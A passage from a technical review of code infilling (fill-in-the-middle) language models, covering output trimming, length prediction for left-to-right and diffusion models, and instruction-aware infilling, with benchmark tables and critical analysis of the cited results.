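For training data, they collected Python functions from GitHub, filtering out poorly documented code, duplicates and anything from the benchmarks. Another language model, Mixtral-8x22B, split each function into a prefix, middle and suffix. The middle could be a random span, a block, a control-flow expression, a library call or an assignment. The researchers kept a split only if joining its pieces gave back the original function. Taking several splits from each function increased the data from one million examples to 5 million but didn't help much. Training for more than about one pass over the data made infilling worse.

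The table shows pass@1 for the instruction-tuned models, first without trimming and then with it.

| Model | Single-line | Multi-line | Random spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 47.1% → 53.3% | 22.4% → 24.3% | 0.9% → 12.4% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 91.6% → 88.7% | 67.4% → 61.0% | 34.2% → 43.0% |
| 14B, original | 43.9% → 46.7% | 27.8% → 27.4% | 3.4% → 12.2% |
| 14B, fine-tuned | 91.7% → 88.8% | 73.4% → 64.3% | 37.6% → 46.8% |
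| 32B, original | 74.7% → 77.0% | 47.7% → 56.9% | 5.9% → 22.7% |
| 32B, fine-tuned | 94.8% → 91.4% | 76.5% → 68.7% | 37.6% → 48.0% |

Fine-tuning the base models gave similar results, with untrimmed averages across the three kinds of gap one to two points lower.

After fine-tuning, trimming lowered every score on whole lines, probably because the rule truncated correct infills that had more lines than the original, such as the earlier five-line version of the digit loop.

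Trimming still added 9 to 10 points on random spans. A whole line ends at a line break, which is easy for a model to learn, but a random span can end inside a word. If the prefix ends with `total = pr` and the suffix is ` * n`, a model that writes the full word `price` produces `total = prprice * n`. Removing the overlapping `pr` fixes the code.

Trimming had a less consistent effect on SAFIM's Python tasks. It raised the fine-tuned models' scores by 5 to 6 points on conditions but lowered them by 2 to 3 points on library calls, even though both usually fill only part of a line.

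Trimming is also limited as a test because it can only make an infill shorter. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on about 100,000 gaps, mostly one line long, to stop them from inventing functions and variables. They measured how often infills matched the original code exactly, with and without cutting them to the original number of lines. On one set of SAFIM blocks, cutting raised the untuned 7B model's score from 13.4% to 37.6%. The fine-tuned model no longer ran on and scored 32.9% either way, which was lower than the untuned model's score with cutting.

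When Erfanian and colleagues fine-tuned their 3B model, its exact matches on multi-line HumanEval gaps fell from 27.1% to 11.0%, and trimming made no difference. They attribute the drop to the short training examples, which taught the model to write short infills even where the gap needed several lines.

### Latency and valid code that nobody wanted

The time available limits how much an editor can do. Erfanian and colleagues estimate that a suggestion is useful only within a few hundred milliseconds of a keystroke. Chi and colleagues' tool showed suggestions from two models side by side once both were ready, and users were less likely to accept either one as the wait grew. The median wait was 1.07 seconds even after the tool was changed to favor faster pairs of models.

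Drawing four infills takes roughly four times as much computation. They can run in parallel, but an editor that compares all four must wait for the slowest. With $q = 0.5$, at least one infill would run to the end of the token budget 94% of the time, making the editor wait the maximum time. Showing the first infill to finish is faster but brings back the strong bias toward short ones.

Trimming needs no extra work from the model, as Gong and colleagues note. But if it happens after generation, the user has already waited for text that the software throws away. Applying the trimming rule during generation avoids this wait. A simple parser rechecks the whole file at every step, so its total time grows with the square of the infill's length. Melcer and colleagues designed their parser to reuse earlier work instead.

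Their paper also describes a failure that a grammar check can't catch, which they call context escape. A programmer puts the cursor between the brackets of a function call, presumably to add an argument. The model closes the bracket, starts a new line and opens a call to a different function, which the original closing bracket completes. The file parses and the infill fits the suffix, but the programmer gets a second function call instead of an argument.

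## Predicting the length of the missing text

Trimming and repeated sampling deal with an infill after the model has written it. A model could also estimate the right length from the prefix and suffix, either before it starts writing or as it writes. How well this can work depends on how much the surrounding text reveals about the length, which is a lot for a single line of code and less for longer gaps. Researchers check these estimates against the length of the original text, but a user may want a different length.

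### Learning how much is left

Horizon-length prediction, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a small second task to ordinary infilling training. At each token of the middle, the model also predicts what share of the middle is still to come. If the middle has $M$ tokens, the target at token $t$ is

$$y_t = \frac{M - t}{M}.$$

For a middle of five tokens, the targets are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. One extra layer turns the model's hidden state $h_t$ into a prediction between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the prediction errors together with the usual next-token loss:

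$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + 0.1 \sum_{t=1}^{M} \left| \sigma(w^\top h_t) - y_t \right|.$$

The extra layer's weights $w$ add less than 0.01% to the model's size. Ding and colleagues discard the layer after training, so the model generates infills the same way as before, with the same amount of computation. Any benefit must therefore come from how training on the extra task changed the rest of the network.

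Predicting the remaining tokens as a share works far better than predicting their raw count. When the smallest model had to predict the raw count, its average SAFIM score fell to 34.9%, from 47.7% without any length task. Raw counts vary widely, which makes the loss vary widely too.

But at the start of an infill, the share of the middle still to be generated depends little on the middle's length. For a middle of $M$ tokens, the first target is $1 - 1/M$, which is 0.98 for 50 tokens and 0.99 for 100, so a model that confuses the two lengths is barely penalized. The difference grows as the infill proceeds, and after 25 tokens the targets are 0.5 and 0.75. This may be why the loss helped less when Ding and colleagues applied it to the first token alone (48.5%) than when they applied it to all of them (50.0%).

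For the main experiment, they continued training four existing models for 200,000 steps, once with the extra loss and once without. The table shows average pass@1 on SAFIM. The last column shows the scores of the models trained without the extra loss after SAFIM's rules trim their infills.

| Model | Ordinary training | With length prediction | Ordinary training, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 47.7% | 50.0% | 52.9% |
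| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 61.4% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 53.4% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.5% | 57.9% | 59.7% |

The extra loss improved all four models, but trimming helped each of them more. The gains from the extra loss were about a quarter to a half as large as those from trimming, but unlike trimming, it doesn't require knowing what type of code is missing. The share of infills with the correct last line in the wrong place, which the paper treats as a sign of poor planning, fell from 5.5–9.9% to 4.4–6.7%.

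The paper's largest reported relative gain, 24%, comes from RepoEval, where StarCoder2 7B matched the original code exactly in 23.3% of cases instead of 18.8%. On a set of 313 real Java bugs, the same model fixed 47 instead of 41, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B fixed 59 instead of 58. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this set is too small to show significant differences.

Two further tests help explain why the method works. Training a model to predict its next four tokens at once lowered the SAFIM average to 46.7%, so looking a few tokens ahead isn't enough. The second test varied the weight of the extra loss between 0.01 and 0.5. The length predictions were best at the highest weight, but every weight improved the infills by a similar amount (1.3 to 1.9 points), so a rough sense of how much text remains seems to provide most of the benefit.

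The method slightly lowered one model's HumanEval score for ordinary left-to-right code, from 26.3% to 25.5%. A model can't predict the distance to a file's natural end because there isn't one; a programmer can always add another function. Ding and colleagues therefore had the model predict how much of the current line was left whenever it trained on ordinary text, which brought the score back to 26.2%.

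Those experiments included no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and later researchers have mostly used other methods to address the length problem. Some changed which spans the model trains on. Others predict the length directly, for diffusion models that need a length before they can start generating.

### Training on complete pieces of code

Training on random character-level spans teaches a model to stop anywhere, even inside a word. In *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025), Gong, Cheung and two colleagues, who also built SAFIM, instead cut training files at the code's structural boundaries.

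Their method starts with a parser, which turns a file into a syntax tree. A function is one piece of the tree, its statements are smaller pieces inside it, and the expressions in those statements are smaller still. The method then chooses the middle in one of two ways, each half of the time:

- It picks a single piece at random, with a probability proportional to the piece's size.
- It draws a random span of characters, finds the smallest piece that contains the span, and takes the run of neighboring parts inside that piece that overlaps the span best. This can give several statements in a row.

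In the paper's example, a binary search contains the lines `mid = (lo + hi) // 2` and `if x < key(a[mid]):`. A random cut removes everything from the `i` of `hi` to the `mid` in the next line, while the syntax-based cut removes the whole condition, `x < key(a[mid])`.

With cuts like this, the end token follows a complete expression, statement or block, and the model learns to stop there. As a result, it fails on random spans unless some of its training data contains them. When Gong and colleagues kept 10% random spans in the infilling data, the model eventually handled random spans as well as one trained with random cuts, though it took longer. This agrees with the earlier comparison of cuts between lines, tokens and characters.

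Gong and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch that differed only in how the middle was chosen. For the 8-billion-parameter models, syntax-based cuts raised SAFIM scores from 50.0% to 55.0% on blocks, from 56.5% to 61.7% on conditions and from 62.9% to 70.3% on library calls. These gains are unsurprising because SAFIM's gaps are also complete pieces of syntax.

The improvement was small on a more independent test, which uses about 32,000 changes that developers made to popular GitHub projects in early 2025. Perplexity per character fell from 1.225 to 1.215 on added code and from 1.172 to 1.164 on edited code. The measure covers only the characters the developer wrote and leaves out the end token, so a model that never stopped could still score well.

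It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better boundaries, because the new method changes the lengths of the middles too. The pieces at each level of a syntax tree together make up roughly the whole file, so if the probability of picking a piece is proportional to its size, each level gets about the same total probability. For example, in a six-level tree where every piece divides into five equal parts, a piece takes up the whole file at the top level, 20% of it at the second and 4% at the third. Only pieces at the top two levels exceed a tenth of the file, so about a third of the middles picked this way are that long, compared with 81% of those picked by making two random cuts.

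Half of the training middles start from a random span and keep roughly their old length. The training data must still contain many more short middles than before, which are closer to what programmers ask for. Gong and colleagues write that isolating the effects of length would take a more careful test, with lengths tuned for each kind of span.

Syntax-based cuts also preserved the pass rate on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. In the models with 1 billion parameters, the rate stayed at 15.9% with syntax-based cuts but fell to 11.6% with random cuts in 70% of training examples. The difference is seven problems out of 164, but another benchmark showed the same pattern. This suggests that infilling training can have more side effects than Bavarian and colleagues found.

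None of this indicates how much text the user wants. A model that always stops at a correct boundary could write either the one-line `area` function or the six-line version with input checks, because both end at the end of a statement.

### Why a diffusion model needs the length first

A left-to-right model can stop after any token, so it needs only a rough estimate of the length. A diffusion language model needs the exact length in advance, because each masked position becomes exactly one token. *Insertion Language Models* (2025) explains that the number of masks between two visible tokens never changes, which fixes the length of the infill.

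In chat, these models can handle an unknown length by starting with more positions than they need and filling the rest with end or padding tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that training doesn't teach the models to do this in a gap with text on both sides, so they fill the spare positions with more code.

In the earlier results, supplying the true length roughly doubled the average pass rate on single-line tasks. In practice, nobody knows the true length, so the software has to estimate it.

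### Searching for the most confident length

Liu and colleagues found that a diffusion model already gives away a good length in its first guess. Their method, Calibrated Adaptive Length (CAL), needs no training of the model and works as follows:

1. Put $L$ masked positions in the gap and run the model once. At each position, note the probability of the most likely token. The average of these probabilities is the confidence $\Phi(L)$.
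2. Divide the confidence by $B(L)$, the confidence that is typical for a gap of that length.
3. Repeat with one more position, then another, and stop after four lengths in a row that don't beat the best score so far. Do the same with fewer positions.
4. Generate the infill with the length that scored best.

The division is necessary because confidence falls as gaps get longer, whatever the text. Positions far from the prefix and suffix have less context to go on. To estimate the typical confidence, Liu and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 128 on 100 tasks, left out any length within four tokens of the right one, and fitted

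$$B(L) = e^{-1.77L} + 0.56\,e^{-0.06L} + 0.24.$$

They used this one curve for all their models and also for prose.

In the paper's example, the missing line is `distance = abs(elem - elem2)`, which has ten tokens including the line break. The table shows some of the lengths that the search tries.

| Positions | Confidence | Typical confidence | Ratio | The model's first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
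| 1 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 1.07 | a line break |
| 4 | 0.956 | 0.681 | 1.40 | `distance =` |
| 6 | 0.926 | 0.631 | 1.47 | `distance = elem2` |
| 7 | 0.820 | 0.608 | 1.35 | `distance = abs(elem2` |
| 8 | 0.979 | 0.587 | 1.67 | `distance = elem - elem2` |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.547 | 1.82 | `distance = abs(elem - elem2)` |
| 12 | 0.604 | 0.513 | 1.18 | `distance = abs(elem abs -2 elemabs)` |

Choosing the length by raw confidence would produce an empty line, because the model predicts a line break with certainty when the gap is one token long. Dividing by the typical confidence for each length moves the highest score to ten tokens. CAL passed 70.4% of the single-line tasks with this correction and 35.8% without it when starting from four positions.

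The table also shows why the search has to continue after the ratio drops. Starting from four positions, the ratio rises until six and drops at seven. A search that stopped at the first drop would choose `distance = elem2`.

Starting from 16 positions, the same search finds the answer only by luck. Its best early score is 1.177, at 17 positions. When it tries smaller numbers, 15, 14 and 13 positions all score lower than that, and one more failure would end the search. But 12 positions score 1.179, just above the previous best, so the search continues to 10.

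CAL's results depend on the length at which the search starts. On single-line tasks, LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, has a pass rate of 73.6% with CAL if the search starts from eight positions, but only 52.6% if it starts from 32. Without CAL, a preset length of 32 gives 49.0%. Averaged over four starting lengths, CAL raises the pass rate from 44.8% to 65.5% on single-line tasks and from 15.4% to 24.3% on gaps of several lines. The search takes between 11 and 18 extra runs of the model.

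For prose, Liu and colleagues hid spans of two to eight tokens and scored each infill with BLEU-2, which measures how many words and word pairs the infill shares with the original. On short stories, the score rose from 15.0 to 19.5. A good infill that used different words from the original would score badly.

### Reading the length from the hidden states

Xu and colleagues replace the search with a single prediction by the small network described earlier, which they call a probe. Their full method, PILL, leaves the diffusion model unchanged and has three stages.

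The probe's inputs are the hidden state at a single masked position in the gap and averages over the last four tokens of the prefix and the first four of the suffix. It predicts the logarithm of the length so that a few very long spans don't dominate training. Xu and colleagues trained each probe on about 196,000 examples from public code and web text, which took around 100 minutes on one graphics card. Training on only 10,000 examples still gave a higher average pass rate than CAL.

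Because a small error in length can ruin an infill, the model writes five versions at once, one at the predicted length, two shorter and two longer. Each is conditioned on the same prefix and suffix but not on the other versions.

Each version's position numbers must be chosen carefully, because they affect how much text the model writes. In one of the paper's examples, one person has 13 books, another has 23, and the model must fill in the total. With two positions to fill, it writes "36". With one position next to an unused number, it writes only "3" or "6", depending on which side the unused number is on. Xu and colleagues avoid unused numbers by spacing each version's tokens evenly over the same interval.

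The method runs the model once more to score all five versions and picks the one with the highest score. The score averages how probable the infill is after the prefix and how probable a few tokens of the suffix are after the infill.

Picking one of the five versions at random gives a pass rate of 51.6% on single-line tasks, always taking the one with the predicted length gives 66.0%, and choosing by the combined score gives 71.4%. Choosing only by how well the suffix follows gives 64.0%, which is worse than always taking the predicted length, because an incorrect infill can still lead smoothly into the suffix.

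The table compares the two methods on single-line tasks with LLaDA, using measurements from Xu and colleagues. The length error is the average distance from the original length, in tokens.

| Method | Pass rate | Length error | Seconds per infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL, starting from 4 | 70.9% | 3.6 | 1.14 |
| CAL, starting from 8 | 73.5% | 3.7 | 1.47 |
| CAL, starting from 16 | 63.8% | 9.1 | 2.28 |
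| CAL, starting from 32 | 50.8% | 24.1 | 3.60 |
| PILL | 71.4% | 2.5 | 1.18 |

The paper's main claim is that PILL is 1.82 times as fast as CAL and more accurate, based on CAL's average over the four starting lengths. With a good starting length, CAL is about as fast and slightly more accurate. Compared with CAL at its best starting length, PILL is more accurate on four of six sets of code tasks, by at most two points, and less accurate on both HumanEval sets. PILL's main advantage is that nobody has to choose a starting length. The best starting length for CAL was eight positions on some sets and 32 on another, and Xu and colleagues identified it from the test results.

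PILL takes 7% longer than generating with a preset length, averaged over lengths from 4 to 32, and 22% longer than generating once at the length it predicts.

Starting from four positions, CAL comes within one token of the original length in 58% of cases, and the probe in 45%. But the probe makes fewer large errors, coming within three tokens in 78% of cases, compared with 71% for CAL.

Xu and colleagues also tested the probe on harder code. They took Java and C/C++ gaps of exactly ten tokens and split them at the median complexity, measured by how deeply the missing code was nested and how many names it shared with its surroundings.

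| Gaps of ten tokens | Average error | Exact | Within two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, simpler | 1.14 | 23.8% | 92.9% |
| Java, more complex | 1.47 | 25.6% | 81.4% |
| C/C++, simpler | 1.59 | 21.7% | 78.3% |
| C/C++, more complex | 1.91 | 21.3% | 70.2% |

The five versions extend two tokens on either side of the prediction, so two tokens is the relevant margin. The estimates stayed fairly accurate in complex code. But every gap in this test had the same length, so a probe that predicted ten tokens regardless of the code would have scored 100%. The test can therefore show how much complexity disturbs an estimate, but not how well the probe distinguishes short gaps from long ones. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only about 45 gaps each. If the groups were that small, the differences between simpler and more complex code could be due to chance.

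The length of the missing text can be partly predicted from its context. For single lines, PILL closes roughly 60% of the difference between LLaDA's average score with preset lengths (45%) and its score with the true length (88%). Longer gaps are harder. When Xu and colleagues trained five probes on different samples of the data, the probes' predictions varied more for longer spans. Predicting lengths can be harder still outside ordinary code completion. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (Xue, Li and Saha, 2026) uses worked examples in the same text to guide the filling of several gaps at once, and concludes that accurate length prediction "remains a challenge".

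### Changing the length while writing

A diffusion model can also correct the length of the missing text while generating it. In *DreamOn*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added two special tokens to existing models. When the model predicts "expand" at a masked position, the software replaces it with two masks. When it predicts "delete", the software removes the position. To train the models to use these tokens, they merged neighboring masked tokens in the training solutions into "expand" tokens and added up to 64 "delete" tokens after the middle. Training took about five hours on eight graphics cards.

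Their results for Dream-Coder, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, give averages over five starting lengths between 4 and 64.

| Dream-Coder | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
| Original, preset length | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Original, true length | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| With DreamOn | 90.8% | 57.1% |
| With DreamOn, starting from the true length | 91.6% | 66.6% |

The original model could already write the missing line in 93.3% of cases when given the right length. Nearly all of the gain from the extra training therefore came from getting the length right, not from better coding ability. On gaps of several lines, starting from the true length still adds almost ten points, so the model doesn't fully correct a poor starting length.

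Other researchers make inserting new positions a more central part of the model. *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) retrained LLaDA in three days to insert masks as it writes, which raised its code infilling score from 52% to 65%. According to *From Interface to Inference* (2026), that model predicts how many masks each place still needs, and the software then draws the actual number at random around the prediction. *Beyond Masks* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses no masks and generates text by inserting tokens.

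This work mostly brings diffusion models level with left-to-right ones. Starting from 64 positions, Dream-Coder with DreamOn passes 92.1% of single-line tasks and 63.8% of multi-line tasks. Wu and colleagues measured 92.6% and 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which relies only on its end token to set the length. They prompted it in the infilling format used in its pretraining, which may explain why it did so much better than the instruction-tuned version that Ahmad and colleagues tested.

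### The author's length and the user's length

A model that predicts the length of an author's missing text is tested against an answer that already exists. Obeying a length that a user requests is a different task, because the user may ask for something the original author didn't write, and the model has to produce working code of that length. The experiments in this section differ in what sets the length and in what a good score means.

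| Measurement | What sets the length | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|
| Length error of CAL and PILL | An estimate from the context | The estimate is close to the author's length |
| Exact match and BLEU-2 | The model or an estimate | The infill resembles the author's text |
| Pass rate on SAFIM, or with CAL, PILL or DreamOn | The model or an estimate | The code works, whatever its length |
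| Pass rate with the true length | The author's text | The code works when it has the author's length |
| Pass rate with a preset length | The researchers, with the same number for every gap | The code works at a length chosen without regard to the gap |

None of these measures whether a model follows a user's request. The runs with the true length come closest, because the model is given the length, but they test only the one length at which a working solution certainly exists. The preset lengths also act as requests, and a diffusion model always matches them to the token, but often by breaking or padding the code. Length compliance and code quality therefore need separate scores.

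The original length isn't the only good one. In about a quarter of single-line tasks, none of PILL's five versions had the original length, but in two fifths of those tasks, at least one version still passed the tests. These passing versions count as mistakes when measured by length error.

A better length estimate can even make the results worse for some users. Suppose a programmer wants the version of `area` that checks its inputs. The context suggests one short line, so PILL would generate five versions within two tokens of that length, all too short to include the checks.

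CAL and PILL both pass a number to the diffusion model as the length, and that number could instead come from the user. Few users would ask for exactly 27 tokens, so the software would have to convert a request such as "about three lines" into a range of lengths and let the model choose within it. A left-to-right model trained with horizon-length prediction can't receive a length this way, because the layer that tracked the remaining length is removed before the model is used. The request would have to be part of the model's input.

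Researchers could test whether a model follows length requests by asking it to fill the same gap with one line and then with five, and checking the length and behavior of each result. A model that only recovers the length of the author's original text would give the same answer both times.

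## Adding an instruction to the infilling format

A model can follow a request about length, or anything else, only if it receives that request. *Don't Complete It!* (2022) says completions are unhelpful mainly because the system does a bad job or the prompt contains too little information for a good suggestion. It proposes rejecting uninformative prompts before they reach the model. Instruction-aware fill-in-the-middle (IFIM), a fine-tuning method from 2025, instead lets the programmer supply the missing information.

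### One more field in the input

IFIM adds an instruction to the prefix and suffix, with its own marker. Suppose the programmer wants the version of the `area` function that checks its inputs. The model could then receive these pieces in order:

| Marker | What follows it |
|---|---|
| Prefix marker | `def area(w, h):` |
| Instruction marker | Raise an error if either side is negative, then compute the area |
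| Suffix marker | `return a` |
| Middle marker | The model writes the check and `a = w * h`, then the end token |

Fine-tuning still uses next-token prediction. For a middle with tokens $m_1, \dots, m_M$, the part of the objective that matters is now

$$\sum_{t=1}^{M} \log P(m_t \mid \text{prefix}, \text{instruction}, \text{suffix}, m_1, \dots, m_{t-1}).$$

When the programmer gives no instruction, the software leaves out the instruction field and sends an ordinary infilling request. An editor that already sends such requests could therefore switch to an IFIM model without changing anything else.

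The extra field also raises the maximum share of users that a single infill can satisfy. That maximum was 60% in the earlier example, where some programmers wanted one line and others wanted input checks. The instruction in the table leaves little doubt about which version this programmer wants, so the maximum rises to nearly 100% if the model follows the instruction.

IFIM marks the instruction with an existing token that almost never occurs in text, and gives that token a new meaning through fine-tuning. Adding a new token to the model's vocabulary would typically mean reinitializing the final layer, which scores every possible next token, and the model could forget things it had learned.

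In an editor, the programmer would write the instruction as a specially marked comment, such as `#!filter out negative numbers`. The software would move it to the instruction field, and could delete the comment once the programmer accepts the suggestion. The programmer would need to write an instruction only when the surrounding code isn't enough.

### Training on synthetic instructions

Public code contains few comments that work as requests for the next few lines, so the developers made their own training data. They took code from OSS-Instruct and evolcodealpaca, two open datasets for instruction tuning, and discarded the original instructions. In each piece of code, they chose one to three consecutive lines at random as the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote a description of those lines. This gave 122,900 examples, 70% of them in Python.

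The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B in two passes over this data. Two workstation graphics cards were enough, so IFIM takes far less computing power than training a model to infill from the start.

### Results with and without instructions

The easier of the two main tests uses 312 single-line tasks from HumanEval. The researchers removed the docstrings (the descriptions at the top of each function) because programmers often work without such thorough documentation.

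The harder test uses 256 tasks from *RepoMasterEval* (2024), which hides snippets of code in real Python and TypeScript projects and checks the infills with unit tests. Its creators measured how well each project's tests caught bugs they had deliberately introduced, and wrote more tests where the existing ones caught too few. To save memory, the IFIM researchers kept only the last 20 lines of each prefix and the first 20 of each suffix.

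GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions for both tests, and the researchers revised the poor ones by hand. The base models received each instruction as a comment at the end of the prefix. The official instruction-tuned versions received a chat prompt to fill the gap. The table shows pass@1.

| Model | HumanEval, no instruction | HumanEval, instruction | Repositories, no instruction | Repositories, instruction |
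|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 68.6% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, IFIM | 78.2% | 93.6% | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, official instruct | 29.8% | 39.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | 76.0% | 91.0% | 10.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, IFIM | 76.3% | 95.8% | 13.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, official instruct | 20.8% | 21.8% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

On HumanEval, the information in a plain comment helped more than the fine-tuning. Adding the comment raised the base models' scores by 15 to 16 points, and IFIM added another 9 points for DeepSeek-Coder and 5 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The comments may have helped so much partly because they restored some of the information lost when the docstrings were removed.

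DeepSeek-Coder improved about as much without instructions as with them. On HumanEval, IFIM raised its score by 9.6 points without an instruction and by 9.0 with one. On the repository tasks, the gains were 8.6 points without an instruction and 10.2 with one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better infilling in general, although better use of instructions could add little to the HumanEval score of a model that already passes 94% of the tasks.

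Qwen2.5-Coder provides better evidence of instruction following on HumanEval, because its results there barely changed without instructions. On the repository tasks, however, it gained five tasks out of 256. Even if IFIM caused no failures on tasks the model had solved before, five improvements would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The reported average relative gain of 52% on these tasks is the mean of 94% for DeepSeek-Coder and 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

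To check whether the models had simply benefited from more code, the researchers also fine-tuned them on the same code without instructions. When tested without instructions, DeepSeek-Coder then passed 72.4% of the HumanEval tasks and 7.0% of the repository tasks, compared with 78.2% and 16.0% after IFIM. So the instructions in the training data helped even on requests that had none. Perhaps training with an instruction that explains why a middle looks the way it does makes a model less likely to learn arbitrary habits from it. The researchers leave the explanation to future work.

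The same control gave a strange result for Qwen2.5-Coder, whose repository score with instructions fell to 0.4%, from 18.4% before any fine-tuning. The developers blame the training data, which consists of short, self-contained functions. But DeepSeek-Coder trained on the same code and fell only from 10.9% to 10.5%, so the collapse may reflect that particular training run more than the value of instructions.

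### The number of HumanEval tasks

The single-line benchmark has 1,033 tasks, not the 1,640 the researchers give, which is the size of the random-span benchmark. Bavarian and colleagues report both sizes. The sample output in *human eval infilling*, OpenAI's code repository for the benchmark, also shows 103,300 single-line answers at 100 per task, which works out to 1,033 tasks.

The wrong total seems to have determined the sample size as well. For a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of five points, the standard formula for a sample from $N$ tasks is

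$$n = \frac{384.16}{1 + 383.16/N}.$$

This gives a sample of 312 for 1,640 tasks and 281 for 1,033. The published examples all replace complete lines and have line numbers in their names, so the tasks are probably single-line. If so, the mistake only made the sample slightly larger than necessary.

### A harsh test for chat models

The official instruction-tuned models scored so low that comparisons with them need care. An instruction raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder's score by only one point, from 20.8% to 21.8%, while the same information raised the base version's score by 15 points. A model that understood the task but returned its answer in the wrong form would show this pattern.

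Other researchers got much higher scores from the same Qwen model. With their own chat prompt, Ahmad and colleagues measured 47.1% on single-line gaps before any trimming. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* used the ordinary infilling markers and reports 61.9%, compared with 71.0% for the base model. Both studies kept the docstrings, so their figures aren't directly comparable with IFIM's, but the second study's 9-point loss is far smaller than the 55-point loss in the IFIM experiments.

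For DeepSeek-Coder, *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* reports a drop from 67.8% to 47.0%. Its task-by-task comparison contradicts this, because the instruction-tuned version solved 81 tasks that the base version failed and failed only 37 that the base version solved. Testing these models with chat prompts makes IFIM's lead over them look larger than it would with infilling markers.

A chat model can also learn to infill within its chat format. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two kinds of training data for this. The first puts the infilling markers inside a chat message, which could also include a written request. The second trains the model to write a search-and-replace edit, which a separate program converts into an ordinary completion for the editor. With equal amounts of training, the edits worked better, probably because they resemble the code changes in the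 model's pretraining data.

### Why a separate field beat a comment

Because a comment can already help a base model, the researchers tested whether training on comments would be enough. They fine-tuned each model on the same instructions in two formats, as comments at the end of the prefix and as text in the separate field.

| Model and test | Base model, comment | Trained on comments | Trained on separate field |
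|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 84.6% | 79.0% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, repositories | 10.9% | 4.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | 89.4% | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, repositories | 18.4% | 18.8% | 20.3% |

Some of these scores differ from the main comparison, although the setup should be the same. DeepSeek-Coder with IFIM, for example, scores 95.9% here and 93.6% there. Differences of about two points, including Qwen2.5-Coder's lead on the repository tasks, therefore mean little. The other three comparisons favor the separate field by 8 to 17 points.

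The likely reason is that text after the instruction marker always describes the missing code, while comments in real code serve many purposes. A comment may describe the function above it, record a bug to fix later, or contain a disabled line of code. A model pretrained on millions of comments learns that the next line often has little to do with the last comment.

The position of the instruction can't explain the difference. DeepSeek-Coder's separate field comes directly after the prefix, where the comment also goes. Qwen2.5-Coder's field normally comes after the suffix, but when the researchers moved it to directly after the prefix, the model still passed 95.2% of the HumanEval tasks, compared with 88.5% when it was trained on comments.

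Training on comments made DeepSeek-Coder perform worse than no training at all, which is harder to explain. The developers suggest that mixing instructions with code confuses the model, but Qwen2.5-Coder hardly changed after training on the same mixture.

### Where to put the instruction

The instruction can go before the prefix, between the prefix and the suffix, or after the suffix. The marker for the gap is in one of these places, depending on the model, and the instruction can go on either side of it, so the researchers tested four orders for each model. Each table cell gives pass@1 with instructions, first on HumanEval and then on the repository tasks.

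| Position of the instruction | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prefix | 92.6%, 19.9% | 78.2%, 12.9% |
| Between prefix and suffix, before the gap marker | 93.6%, 21.1% | 95.2%, 19.5% |
| Between prefix and suffix, after the gap marker | 91.6%, 20.3% | – |
| After the suffix, before the middle marker | 92.3%, 19.1% | 95.8%, 20.3% |
| After the suffix and the middle marker | – | 93.6%, 18.0% |

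With the instruction before the prefix, Qwen2.5-Coder scored below the base model, which had 91.0% and 18.4% with a comment. For DeepSeek-Coder, this position worked about as well as the others.

The developers recommend putting the instruction directly before the marker for the middle, explaining that this places it immediately before the code to be generated. This isn't true for DeepSeek-Coder, whose format marks the gap between the prefix and the suffix but has the model write the infill after the suffix. The whole suffix therefore separates the best-placed instruction from the infill. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the order that puts the instruction closest to the infill scored slightly lower than the recommended one.

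The developers report that their recommended position beats the average of the others by 4.1 points on HumanEval. Without the one failure, the advantage shrinks to about 1.4 points, which is within the variation between their own experiments.

Fine-tuning had damaged the failed model's ordinary infilling, so even its failure may not be due to the instruction's position. When the programmer gives no instruction, the instruction field disappears and the model receives exactly the same input as the base model. It still passed only 60.3% of the HumanEval tasks, compared with 76.0% for the base model.

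Another experiment, which varied the share of training examples with instructions, produced similar damage. DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score rose steadily with that share, from 84.6% with none to 93.6% with all of them. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 94.9% when either a quarter or three quarters of its examples had instructions, but 73.4% when half did. There is no obvious reason for half to be a bad amount. Unstable training would explain both failures, and repeating each run a few times with different random seeds would show whether it was the cause.

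For Qwen2.5-Coder, a quarter was also nearly as good as the full share the developers recommend. It gave the same repository score with instructions (20.3%) and a higher HumanEval score without them (79.2% compared with 76.3%).

### When the instruction contradicts the code

An instruction that describes the original code can help a model guess what the surrounding code already implies. This makes it hard to tell whether the model is following the instruction or using the context better. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 rewrite the HumanEval instructions to ask for different code that would still run.

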